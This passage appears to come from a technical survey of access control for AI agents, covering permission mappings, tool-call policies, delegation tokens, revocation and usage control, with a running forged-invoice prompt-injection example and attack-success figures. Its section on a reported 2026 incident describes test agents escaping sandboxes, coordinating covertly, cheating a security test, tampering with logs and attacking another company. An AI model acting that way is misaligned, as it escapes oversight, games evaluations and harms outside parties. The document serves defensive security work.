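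A browser agent clicks on pages instead of sending named parameters to an API, so AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of each page to resources and actions. For example, the file links a calendar grid to reading June and a "Save" button to writing. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every part that requires a permission the agent lacks. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

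Any part of a page that the file doesn't mention needs no permission and stays visible. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because most headings, logos and menus aren't sensitive. However, a fail-safe default would do the opposite and deny access to anything the file doesn't list. If the bank added a "pay again" button to its website, the agent could use it until someone updated the file.

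Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on two tasks with agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. In one, AC4A protected the history of earlier tic-tac-toe games. With no permissions the agent couldn't see the history, with read permission it could see but not delete it, and with write permission it could delete it.

The other task was booking a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June 2026 in the calendar, the agent could check the user's availability, but it couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights once it had read permission, but booking a particular flight and reading the credit card each needed a further permission. In the browser, the flights were visible, but a car rental pop-up stayed covered.

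The checks gave the intended result in each scenario. But the researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand, and they don't report how often attacks succeed or how many tasks agents complete. The demonstrations show that the mechanism can enforce a set of permissions, but not how well an agent can do its job under them.

AC4A also can't yet compare amounts. In Sharma and Grossman's example, to allow only purchases under $200, an application would need a separate resource type for them. The $10,000 rule would also need its own resource type. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent given write permission to change one event can later delete another event on the same date.

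Sharma and Grossman regard the mappings as the most significant practical limitation, because someone has to write them and keep them correct as applications change. For example, their sample function for a calendar chooses the action from words in the call's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats any other name as a read. It doesn't check for "delete", so if the calendar gained a call named "delete event", the agent would need only read permission to use it.

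### Rules on the details of tool calls

Comparing amounts is easy in Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, that checks the name and details of each tool call. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern in text. In simplified form, two rules for the invoice agent might be:

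- allow "release payment" when amount ≤ 10,000 and account is in the list of supplier accounts
- allow "send mail" when the recipient is in the list of supplier addresses

For each proposed call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls and then moving to those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed, and if none applies, Progent blocks it. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining why a call was blocked and can continue with the rest of its task. The thief's account isn't on the list, so Progent would block payment of the forged invoice and the agent could go on to the next one.

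In the experiments, a language model wrote most of the rules from the user's request and revised them as the agent learned more. Since an attacker might influence these revisions, an ordinary program compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it would allow any call that the old one blocked. For example, software could narrow "send a message to anyone" to "send a message to Alice" without approval, but would need approval to widen it again. Progent compares the two policies using a solver, a program that can establish whether a logical formula holds for all possible values.

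Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material that tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, while Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Test and agent's model | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
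| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with at most a slight drop for some models. These figures assume a careless user who approves every request for a wider policy. On AgentDojo, the first policy without later revisions cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 39.9% to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded. That result assumes a very attentive reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers or add a malicious address to a list. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, which should make such attention easier to sustain.

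Checking the details of each call as well as the tool's name seems important. An earlier defence asked a model which tools a task needed and removed the others. It let more attacks through than Progent and prevented more legitimate work, because it had to allow a tool completely or not at all. The company would face the same choice if it controlled the agent only by whether its role includes "send mail".

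The results are weaker evidence about attacks that need no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, since Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. A real supplier could use the same gap to inflate its invoice from $6,000 to $9,000, unless the company also compared the amount with the order. Companies with newer models may also gain less than the drop from 39.9% suggests, because the GPT-4o figures come from a version released in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks without Progent. On the other hand, three attacks designed to manipulate the model that writes the policies raised the success rate only slightly.

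Sharma and Grossman point out that Progent's conditions apply to one tool at a time. If the company adds another payment tool, somebody has to write the list of supplier accounts into a rule for that tool too. Progent also doesn't cover clicks on a screen. AC4A would cover both the new tool and the clicks with a permission on each account, if the mappings are correct. The company could combine the two, using AC4A for the ledger months and supplier accounts and Progent for the limit on the amount.

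### Who supplies the attributes

A rule is only as reliable as its inputs. Hu and colleagues describe how different departments in an ordinary company have authority over different attributes. The security department might issue clearances, while human resources maintains names. An access control list depends mainly on the object's owner, but an ABAC rule also depends on everyone who issues an attribute. With an agent, one of those issuers may be the model that the rule is supposed to restrain.

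A mail tool might require a "purpose" for each message, which the model fills in, and a rule might let the agent send ledger entries only when the purpose is "supplier query". A forged invoice can contain instructions to email the whole ledger to a stranger and give "supplier query" as the purpose. If the model follows them, the decision point evaluates the rule correctly and still permits the message, because it checks only what the model wrote in the field.

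Sensitivity labels can fail in the same way. In the guide, an object's attributes come from its creator or from software that scans it. If the agent summarises the ledger in a new file, the agent is the creator and may wrongly label the file "public". Labels that follow the data from one file to the next can prevent this.

The model also chooses the amount and account number in a payment, but those are safer to use in a rule. If a call asks the payment system to send $8,200 to a certain account, the system sends exactly that, so the values are accurate even if an attacker chose them. By contrast, the model can write "supplier query" in a field when the message is something else. A rule can therefore rely on details that determine what the tool does, but should get everything else from a source the agent can't change. The supplier's name on a payment needs particular care if the bank ignores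 it and uses only the account number.

The clerk's grant is a better source for the purpose of a call. When she starts the job, the software can record "October supplier invoices" as the session's purpose and attach it to every call, without letting the model edit it. This doesn't prove that a particular message serves that purpose, but it stops the agent from claiming another one. The company can also use the model's judgement, but only to restrict access. The system can restrict a file that the model marks as sensitive and ignore the label when the model marks a file as harmless. An attacker who controls the model can then use its labels to block some legitimate work, but not to gain access.

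A separate model could judge the purpose or sensitivity instead. This removes the direct conflict of interest, but if the second model reads the same forged invoice, it may make the same mistake (see the previous section).

Surapani and colleagues include the source of information in the access decision. Their description of a tool call covers the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and details, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the information came from. The agent needs to supply only the operation, target and details. ToolFence, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, similarly checks where sensitive values in a call come from. It could require the account number to come from the supplier directory, and would then reject a number copied from an email even before anyone compared it with the one in the directory.

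Hu and colleagues also suggest recording details of each attribute value, such as who issued it, how recent it is and how often someone checks it. The decision point could then refuse any value that came from the agent, or an order status more than a minute old.

### Where to put the enforcement point

The company has several places to put the check, and each gives it different information.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it can miss |
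|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | the tool's name, the details of the call and the current task | what the tool does once it runs, and actions that don't use a wrapped tool |
| Browser | parts of a page or requests to websites | actions outside the browser and errors in the page mappings |
| Operating system | files, programs and network connections | what a permitted connection is for |
| Receiving service | every request that reaches the service, and the service's own records | the task or text behind the request, and anything the agent does elsewhere |

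A tool wrapper is software between the agent and a tool. It is the easiest place to apply a rule that depends on the clerk's grant, but it covers only the calls that go through it. Progent, for example, can run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent, but it then misses tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code. A wrapper also has trouble with very general tools. If the agent may run any script, the wrapper receives only the call to run it, and the script may then read files and contact websites without making another tool call.

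Checks in the browser cover websites that offer no suitable API. AC4A hides parts of the page, whereas ceLLMate, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, intercepts the browser's requests. Interception can also cover buttons missing from the page mapping, because a button has to send a request before anything happens. Someone still has to work out which requests move money. Neither approach helps if the agent uses a different program.

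The operating system can confine all the programs that an agent starts, including scripts. AgentBound does something similar for the servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. A company could use such a system to let the agent's programs connect only to the bank. This works well for blocking connections that the agent shouldn't use, but poorly for controlling what it does over the allowed ones, because at this level a payment of $90 can look much like one of $90,000, particularly if the connection is encrypted.

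The receiving service gets the request whichever route the agent took. For the invoice agent, that service is the payment system, which also has the most reliable information about whether a payment has already gone out. It therefore seems the best place to enforce limits on amounts and accounts, although it lacks information about the reason for the payment. The company can write the rules for its own payment system, but probably not for a supplier's website or an outside email service.

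Even a correctly placed check can approve an action on one object and let the agent act on a different one. For example, a payment tool might accept a nickname such as "main supplier account", which a colleague could reassign to a different account number between the check and the payment. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, which identifies the actual object before deciding and confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

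A sensible setup for the invoice agent would enforce the payment rule in the payment system, check the task and recipients in the tool wrapper, and block other connections through the operating system. The company would have more to maintain, because a new supplier or a change to the ledger might require updates in more than one place.

### Agents outside the checks

An incident in July 2026 showed how important it is for access checks to cover every route. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and outside investigators each published their findings on the same day in August.

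According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, based this account on six days of work at OpenAI. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

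*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers a period involving about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the security test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the test's scorer to accept the cheating, including by tampering with logs.

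Separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents, because a channel between them remained open. To enforce a rule that each agent works alone, a system has to check every channel through which agents could exchange messages. Rules on each agent's listed tools would have had the same limitation if the agents could communicate or reach the internet some other way. Once their requests reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's rules no longer applied, and only Hugging Face's own checks could block the requests.

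The attempts to influence the scorer point to a similar risk for attributes. A scorer and a decision point both base their results on records, so an agent that can change those records can change the result without changing the rule. The logs and attributes therefore need to be stored where the agent can't write to them, even if it escapes its sandbox.

The invoice agent could get around its rules with much less effort. If the clerk once emailed her bank password to a colleague, the agent could find it in the mailbox it has permission to read. If the bank accepts that password from any computer, the agent could then make a payment through the bank's website, bypassing both the tool wrapper and the company's payment system. The bank would treat the request as the clerk's.

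## Passing authority to agents and sub-agents

With the clerk's bank password, the agent would have authority nobody meant to give it. A program can also do harm with authority it needs, if someone who lacks that authority can steer it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

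### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the company let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let the compiler overwrite the billing information.

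Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics under the company's authority and debugging output under the user's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Checking the file names that users supplied wouldn't have solved this, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file in SYSX, and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

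An agent that uses a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, has the same problem as an agent with its own role. Suppose the clerk, the payroll team and a trainee all use the invoice agent through an account called "invoice-service". The account needs every permission their jobs require, so the trainee can use the agent to do things her own permissions don't allow.

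The log shows that invoice-service released $9,000 at 14:02, but not whether the trainee, the clerk or a stranger who emailed a forged invoice caused the payment. To find out, an investigator would need to know who gave the agent the task, what authority that person passed on, and which text led the agent to pay.

Surapani and colleagues propose keeping a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where information came from and where it may flow. An enforcement point would check both before each call. For the forged invoice, the delegation graph shows that the clerk let the agent make payments, while the provenance graph shows that the new account number came from a stranger's email.

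### Delegating a role

The company could let the clerk lend the agent one of her roles instead of giving the agent a powerful account. *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) extends RBAC to allow this. The model was meant for people, such as a professor who gives a teaching assistant the key to her office, but most of it also works for agents.

Each role has original members, whom an administrator assigned, and delegate members, whom an original member brought in. If UAO and UAD are the two sets of assignments, then

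UA = UAO ∪ UAD and UAO ∩ UAD = ∅

The relation can-delegate ⊆ R × R controls who may delegate to whom. If it contains the pair (a, b), an original member of role a can make an original member of role b a delegate member of a. In the invoice example, the administrator would add the pair (Payments Clerk, Invoice Agent). The clerk could then lend the Payments Clerk role to the agent for 30 days, but not to an agent that handles customer complaints. Every delegated membership ends after a set duration.

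In the basic model, a user delegates a whole role and the recipient can't delegate it further, so the invoice agent couldn't pass its membership on to a sub-agent. Barka and Sandhu describe extensions that relax both rules. One allows a second delegation. Another marks some permissions as non-delegable, so the company could let the clerk delegate the permission to prepare payments but not the permission to release them. *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* leaves out longer chains because they are very complicated.

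The paper also warns that time limits are not enough, since a delegate can do great harm before the time runs out. It therefore lets any original member of the role withdraw a delegation. Letting only the person who delegated withdraw it avoids friction between colleagues, but can leave a misbehaving delegate in place for longer. The wider rule seems better for an agent, because if the clerk is on leave when the agent starts paying a thief, any other payments clerk can stop it.

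However, because any original member of a role can withdraw a delegation, the basic model doesn't need to record who made it, so a company that wants to know whose authority the agent was using has to add that record. Role delegation also doesn't solve Hardy's problem. If two people each lend the agent a role and both roles are active, the agent's session has the permissions of both, and nothing ties a request to the person it is for.

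### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a resource that also carries the authority to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could no longer direct the output there. Hardy feared at first that capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but his capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable ones because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

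Capability lists and access control lists can store the same access matrix, but Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* compares formal models of the two kinds of system and proves that they are fundamentally different. In Hardy's example, the difference is that the compiler passed the operating system a name and the system looked for any authority that covered it, whereas with a capability the compiler would have to present the authority itself.

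Capabilities also suit delegation because a system can enforce attenuation, the rule that a holder can pass on authority only unchanged or narrowed. Someone who can read and write the ledger could pass on a capability to read only October's entries, and the recipient could narrow it further but never widen it.

Tymshare's compiler would always use the user's capability for the user's output, because a programmer wrote it that way. In an agent, a language model may choose which capability to use. If it can use capabilities from both the clerk and the payroll team in one session, an injected instruction could lead it to pick the wrong one. The software around the model should therefore make available only the capabilities that belong to the current request. This would not stop the forged invoice, which arrives while the agent is working for the clerk. The thief would still succeed if the clerk's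 capability allowed payment to any account, but not if it allowed payment only to the account on file for a particular supplier.

### A chain from clerk to sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent for each supplier, which compares that supplier's invoices with the orders in the ledger and prepares the payments. The permission sets along the chain are:

- P(clerk) = {read mail, send mail, read ledger, write ledger, prepare payment, release payment}
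- P(agent) = {read mail, send mail, read ledger, prepare payment, release payment}
- P(sub-agent) = {read ledger, prepare payment}

The sets shrink from six permissions to five to two, and each contains only permissions from the one before:

P(sub-agent) ⊆ P(agent) ⊆ P(clerk)

The conditions on the permissions have to narrow as well. Otherwise, the sub-agent could have fewer kinds of access than the agent but reach more of the ledger.

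| Condition | Clerk | Agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries | all months | October | October, one supplier |
| Payments to | any supplier | suppliers in the directory | one supplier |
| Authority ends | when she leaves the job | after 30 days | after one hour |

Now suppose the sub-agent finds an error in the ledger and asks the agent for permission to correct it. The system subtracts the agent's permissions from what the sub-agent would then have:

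{read ledger, write ledger, prepare payment} − P(agent) = {write ledger}

The system refuses because the agent never received permission to write to the ledger and so can't pass it on to the sub-agent. The clerk does have that permission, so the check has to compare the sub-agent's permissions with the agent's as well as the clerk's.

Attenuation doesn't limit the combined spending of sub-agents. If the agent has a ceiling of $50,000, it can give eight sub-agents ceilings of $10,000 each. Each sub-agent's ceiling is lower than the agent's, but together they could commit $80,000. Enforcing the company's monthly cap requires a shared running total.

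Attenuation also doesn't stop the sub-agent from using the agent as its deputy. The sub-agent can't release payments, but it can report that an invoice matches its order and is ready to pay. If the agent trusts the report and releases the payment, the sub-agent has caused a payment it had no permission to release. The payment system still needs to check the order and the account number itself.

### How current systems carry delegated authority

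Most delegation on the web uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller consents once, and an authorization server issues the calendar a token that the airline accepts, even when the traveller is offline.

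According to *AI Identity* (2026), this arrangement assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes in a single step from one client to one service. Neither assumption holds when an agent starts a sub-agent on day 20. The paper says that developers who use OAuth without changes must either let the agent replay the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key, and that both make it hard to hold anyone accountable. It also reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace the authority back to a person.

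Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, lets the agent trade its token for another, such as a narrower one for the sub-agent. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that the authorization server has to do the narrowing and that the new token has no record of the original chain. The second objection is too strong, because the standard has an optional field that can list the current actor and any earlier ones. But services aren't supposed to base access decisions on the earlier actors.

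OAuth tokens usually express permissions as short labels, such as "payments". Rich Authorization Requests, another extension, lets a client request permission in structured fields, such as an action, an amount and a payee. The clerk could then approve "prepare payments of up to $9,000 to this supplier".

#### Tokens that a holder can narrow

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the server that issued it. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the payment system has a secret key k and issues the agent a token with the identifier id and one restriction, c₁ = "October invoices". It computes

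s₀ = HMAC(k, id) and s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and gives the agent id, c₁ and s₁. To narrow the token, the agent adds c₂ = "prepare only", computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), and gives the sub-agent id, c₁, c₂ and s₂. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way. It can't remove c₂, because it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. When the sub-agent presents the token, the payment system recomputes the codes from k and checks both restrictions.

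Prakash points out that every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key and could therefore forge one. This matters little if the company's own payment system both issues and checks the token, but more if the agent also uses outside services. His Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) instead uses digital signatures, which services can verify with a public key that can't be used to forge them.

An AIP token is a chain of signed blocks. The first block sets the permissions, budget, expiry and maximum number of delegations, and each later block names the next agent and narrows what that agent may do. In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent with a budget of $5.00 gives a research agent $0.50 and permission to search and browse. The research agent then gives a temporary agent $0.10 and permission only to search. Verification fails if a block grants more authority than the previous block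 allows. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block that reports the result and the cost, but by default nobody else confirms that report.

#### Proposals that identify the user and the agent

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that provides information about the user. They combine a token that identifies the user, a token that identifies the agent, and a delegation token. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out the agent's scope and the conditions under which the delegation is valid. The tokens can also give a service information about the agent's limitations. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever the physician can. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the written records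 alone. With information about this limitation, the portal could request a human review of the video.

A related proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires systems to validate the whole delegation chain and ensure that nobody passes on more permission than they have.

*SAGA* (2025) focuses on which agents may contact each other. Each user sets a contact policy for her agents, and a central Provider enforces it when another agent first makes contact. The two agents then reuse an access token without involving the Provider. This saves time, but a change in the user's policy may not affect a token that the other agent already has.

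All these designs leave some decisions to the service that receives the request:

| Mechanism | What the service can verify | What the service still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | the authorization server issued the token with these permissions | establish who delegated earlier in the chain, if the token doesn't record it |
| Rich Authorization Requests | the authorization server approved these details | interpret the fields and keep the action within them |
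| Macaroon | nobody has removed a restriction | evaluate each restriction and protect the secret key |
| Delegation token from South and colleagues | this user authorized this agent | enforce the scope and check for withdrawal |
| *SAGA* token | this agent may contact that one | decide whether to carry out each request |
| Prakash's AIP token | who delegated to whom, and that no step widened the authority | deal with misuse inside the permitted scope |

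The AIP token also doesn't track total spending. Each budget limits only one token, so the software that runs the agents has to add up what they spend. The eight sub-agents with $10,000 each would all have valid tokens.

Prakash tested AIP with six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens rejected four of the six kinds but missed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation with no stated reason. AIP has explicit rules against all six, so the result shows that those rules work, but not how well the protocol would resist other attacks. Any text that isn't blank satisfies the rule requiring a reason, so an agent could write "supplier query" there as easily as in the purpose field from the previous section. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In a test with two calls to a language model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about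 2.75 seconds, though everything except the model ran on one computer.

The first version of AIP has no working system for withdrawing tokens and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent that runs continuously for 30 days would need more than 720 of them. Nobody will approve each one, so software has to issue them. If that software checks the clerk's grant before every renewal, withdrawing the grant ends the agent's access within an hour. If it renews tokens without checking, the short lifetime does little more than limit how long a stolen token works.

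Another approach keeps credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* describes a vault that holds the credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief who copies the reference gains nothing usable, and the company can withdraw access by cancelling the reference. SUDP, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, also ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A custodian holds the credential, validates the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. With SUDP, the clerk could approve a particular payment without trusting the agent to submit it correctly.

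These systems would work only if services adopted them, and many tool servers have started with little security. Prakash cites a 2025 Knostic scan of about 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers, none of which had any authentication.

### Withdrawing authority from a shared sub-agent

In a simple chain, withdrawing one delegation should remove everything that depends on it, which Barka and Sandhu call cascading revocation. If Alice delegates a role to Bob and he delegates it to Charlie, Bob and Charlie both lose it when Alice withdraws Bob's membership or loses her own. Barka and Sandhu foresaw complications when a delegate has more than one sponsor, which can easily happen when several agents share a specialised sub-agent.

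Suppose the clerk's invoice agent and an auditor's agent both use the same matching agent to compare invoices with orders. The matching agent in turn uses a currency agent to convert amounts. The delegations form a graph:

- clerk → invoice agent → matching agent → currency agent
- auditor → audit agent → matching agent → currency agent

The clerk finds that the invoice agent has been passing on forged invoices and withdraws that agent's delegation to the matching agent. If the system removes the matching agent and everything below it, the auditor's work stops too, although her delegation is still valid.

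Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority in such a case. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that someone can reach by following delegations from a trusted starting point, here the clerk or the auditor. If e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where \ means "without". These are the agents for which every path of authority ran through e. The matching agent and the currency agent are still reachable through the auditor, so T is empty and both keep working. Without the auditor, T would contain them both. That includes the currency agent even if another company runs it, whereas a system that withdraws authority only within the clerk's company would miss it.

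When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the system must calculate their effects together. Suppose the company suspects the matching agent itself and withdraws the delegations from both the invoice agent and the audit agent. Each withdrawal alone leaves the other path open, so T is empty both times. If the system calculates the two results separately and then combines them, the matching agent keeps its authority even though no path to the agent remains. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs. In about 21% of cases, some agent kept authority it should have lost.

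The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. In 320 cases they examined, an agent had another source of authority. VERA preserved that agent's access every time, whereas the method of removing everything below the withdrawn delegation never did. This comparison was bound to favour VERA because VERA's own definition determined the right answer. It is more informative that 13 of the 25 combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority, though the researchers had designed the workflows. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of outside applications, and 31 contained a component with more than one incoming connection. Multiple sources of authority therefore seem common enough to matter, although these graphs show how the applications were built, not how often anyone withdraws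 authority.

VERA also guards against a system that hides a delegation still in force to make an agent appear to have lost its authority. The organisation that runs each agent signs a list of the delegations the agent has accepted. A service checking the clerk's withdrawal could then find the auditor's delegation on the agent's list.

The system has to do this calculation separately for each permission. The matching agent can read the ledger for both the clerk and the auditor, but it can prepare payments only for the clerk. After the clerk's authority is withdrawn, the agent should still be able to read the ledger but not prepare payments. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that a task started under the clerk's authority shouldn't continue just because the agent still has the auditor's. Their protocol requires the system to switch the task explicitly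 to the other source of authority, and only if that source is sufficient by itself. Otherwise the task could keep relying on the clerk's withdrawn authority while being attributed to the auditor.

Some actions need several people at once, which VERA's rule doesn't cover because it treats every path as an alternative. Zhu and Wang instead record each smallest set of sources that would be enough:

- to read the ledger: {clerk} or {auditor}
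- to release a $14,000 payment: {clerk, manager}

If the clerk withdraws her authority, {auditor} still supports reading the ledger, but no remaining set supports the payment, because the manager's approval can't replace the clerk's grant.

Even a correct withdrawal takes time to reach the services that must enforce it. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of operations that could still go through after a withdrawal as v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of operations, TTL is how long a service relies on a stored copy of the authority, and δ is the delay before notice of the withdrawal arrives. If the matching agent makes 2 calls a minute, services store its authority for 10 minutes, and notice takes 5 minutes to arrive, the agent could make 2 × (10 + 5) = 30 calls after the clerk has withdrawn its authority. Storing the authority for only 1 minute would reduce that to 12, but services would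 have to check it more often.

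## How the usage control model works

Even if a service receives prompt notice that a permission has been withdrawn, an access already under way continues unless the service checks again. Usage control (UCON) is a model in which the system can keep checking while someone uses a resource. Park and Sandhu proposed it as a new foundation for access control in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). The "ABC" stands for the model's three kinds of check: authorizations, obligations (which they spell "oBligations") and conditions.

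Park and Sandhu objected that a right in the access matrix exists whether or not the subject is using it. Once a cell contains "read", the subject can read the object repeatedly until someone revokes the right. This works for an employee and a shared file, but sellers of e-books and music wanted other terms, such as a dollar for each hour of listening, and some control over a file after the buyer had it. Many of Park and Sandhu's examples came from digital rights management, the technology these sellers used. Other researchers had already extended the matrix for particular uses, but Park and Sandhu thought the extensions were ad hoc and had no common basis.

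UCON, like ABAC, determines whether a subject has a right when the subject attempts the access. Park and Sandhu argue that even access control lists often work this way in practice, because a list may name a group and the system looks up the subject's membership when the request arrives. UCON goes beyond ABAC because the decision can continue during the access, and the access itself can change the attributes.

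### The eight components

The examples in this table come from an imaginary online bookshop.

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects (S) | those who hold or exercise rights | a reader |
| Subject attributes, ATT(s) | properties of a subject | $25 of prepaid credit |
| Objects (O) | what the rights apply to | an e-book |
| Object attributes, ATT(o) | properties of an object, alone or together with a right | a price of $10 to read |
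| Rights (R) | kinds of access | read, print |
| Authorizations (A) | tests of the attributes and the requested right | the credit covers the price |
| Obligations (B) | actions that someone must perform | accepting a licence agreement |
| Conditions (C) | tests of the surroundings | the time is within opening hours |

For simplicity, Park and Sandhu let a subject represent one person. The subject doesn't need a unique identity, so a reader could spend prepaid credit anonymously, but the shop couldn't then hold her accountable.

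The person who must fulfill an obligation may not be the one requesting access. For example, a parent may have to agree before a child can join an online community. Obligations in UCON differ from duties that apply regardless of any access request, such as a programmer's weekly progress report.

Attributes can determine which obligations and conditions apply. For example, a shop might ask only new customers to accept the licence, then record each acceptance so that it doesn't have to ask again. A condition itself contains no subject or object attributes, and checking it can't change any.

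The three kinds of check overlap. Suppose a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present. Park and Sandhu express this rule as a condition (a senior doctor is on duty at the current time), an obligation (a senior doctor has agreed to be there) and an authorization (the junior doctor's attributes include a senior colleague on duty). They leave the choice to the system's designer.

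### Checks during use and attributes that change

Park and Sandhu's first new property is continuity, which means the system can run its checks during an access as well as before it. If an ongoing check fails, the system stops the access.

The model's second feature is mutability. A mutable attribute changes as a result of access, whereas only an administrator can change an immutable one. Suppose Alice has $25 of credit and pays $10 each time she opens an e-book. The first reading leaves her with $15 and the second with $5, so the system refuses the third without anyone having to revoke her access. The $50,000 monthly cap in the invoice example needs a mutable attribute.

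Policy languages of the time couldn't fully express this. In XrML, a language for digital rights, a publisher could state that a student may play a file five times. But XrML left the counting to the application, so it couldn't express that three plays remain after the student has used two. Park and Sandhu found similar shortcomings in XACML, the policy language described in the section on attribute rules.

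### The grid of core models

Each kind of check can take place before use ("pre") or during use ("on", for ongoing). The system can update attributes before, during or after use, or not at all. Park and Sandhu combine these choices into a grid and keep the 16 combinations they expect to be useful.

| Check | 0: no updates | 1: update before | 2: update during | 3: update after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
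| preA: authorization before use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| onA: authorization during use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| preB: obligation before use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| onB: obligation during use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| preC: condition before use | yes | no | no | no |
| onC: condition during use | yes | no | no | no |

Alice's e-book purchase is preA1, because the system checks her credit and reduces it before she reads. A music library that charges members $1 an hour could use preA3, checking Alice's membership before she listens and adding the cost to her account when the music stops. Real systems will mostly combine several of these models.

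The condition rows have only one "yes" each because evaluating a condition can't update an attribute. The grid omits preA2 and preB2 because, without an ongoing check, an update during use can affect only future requests, so it can wait until the use ends. A year later, Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues restored both models in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, since such an update may also affect another access still in progress. Suppose Alice plays music and streams a film at the same time, paying for both from one balance, and only the film has an ongoing check. If the system doesn't deduct the cost of the music until the music ends, the film may continue after her money has run out.

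#### A pre-authorization

The simplest model, preA0, has this definition:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

If the system allows subject s to exercise right r on object o, then the authorization test must be true. The arrow points only one way, so passing the test is necessary but may not be sufficient, and a designer can add further requirements. For the e-book, the test and the update that makes it preA1 are:

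allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)

preUpdate: credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r)

#### An ongoing condition

The ongoing models allow every request and then stop the access if a check fails. Suppose a day-shift worker may use a file only between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m.:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ true

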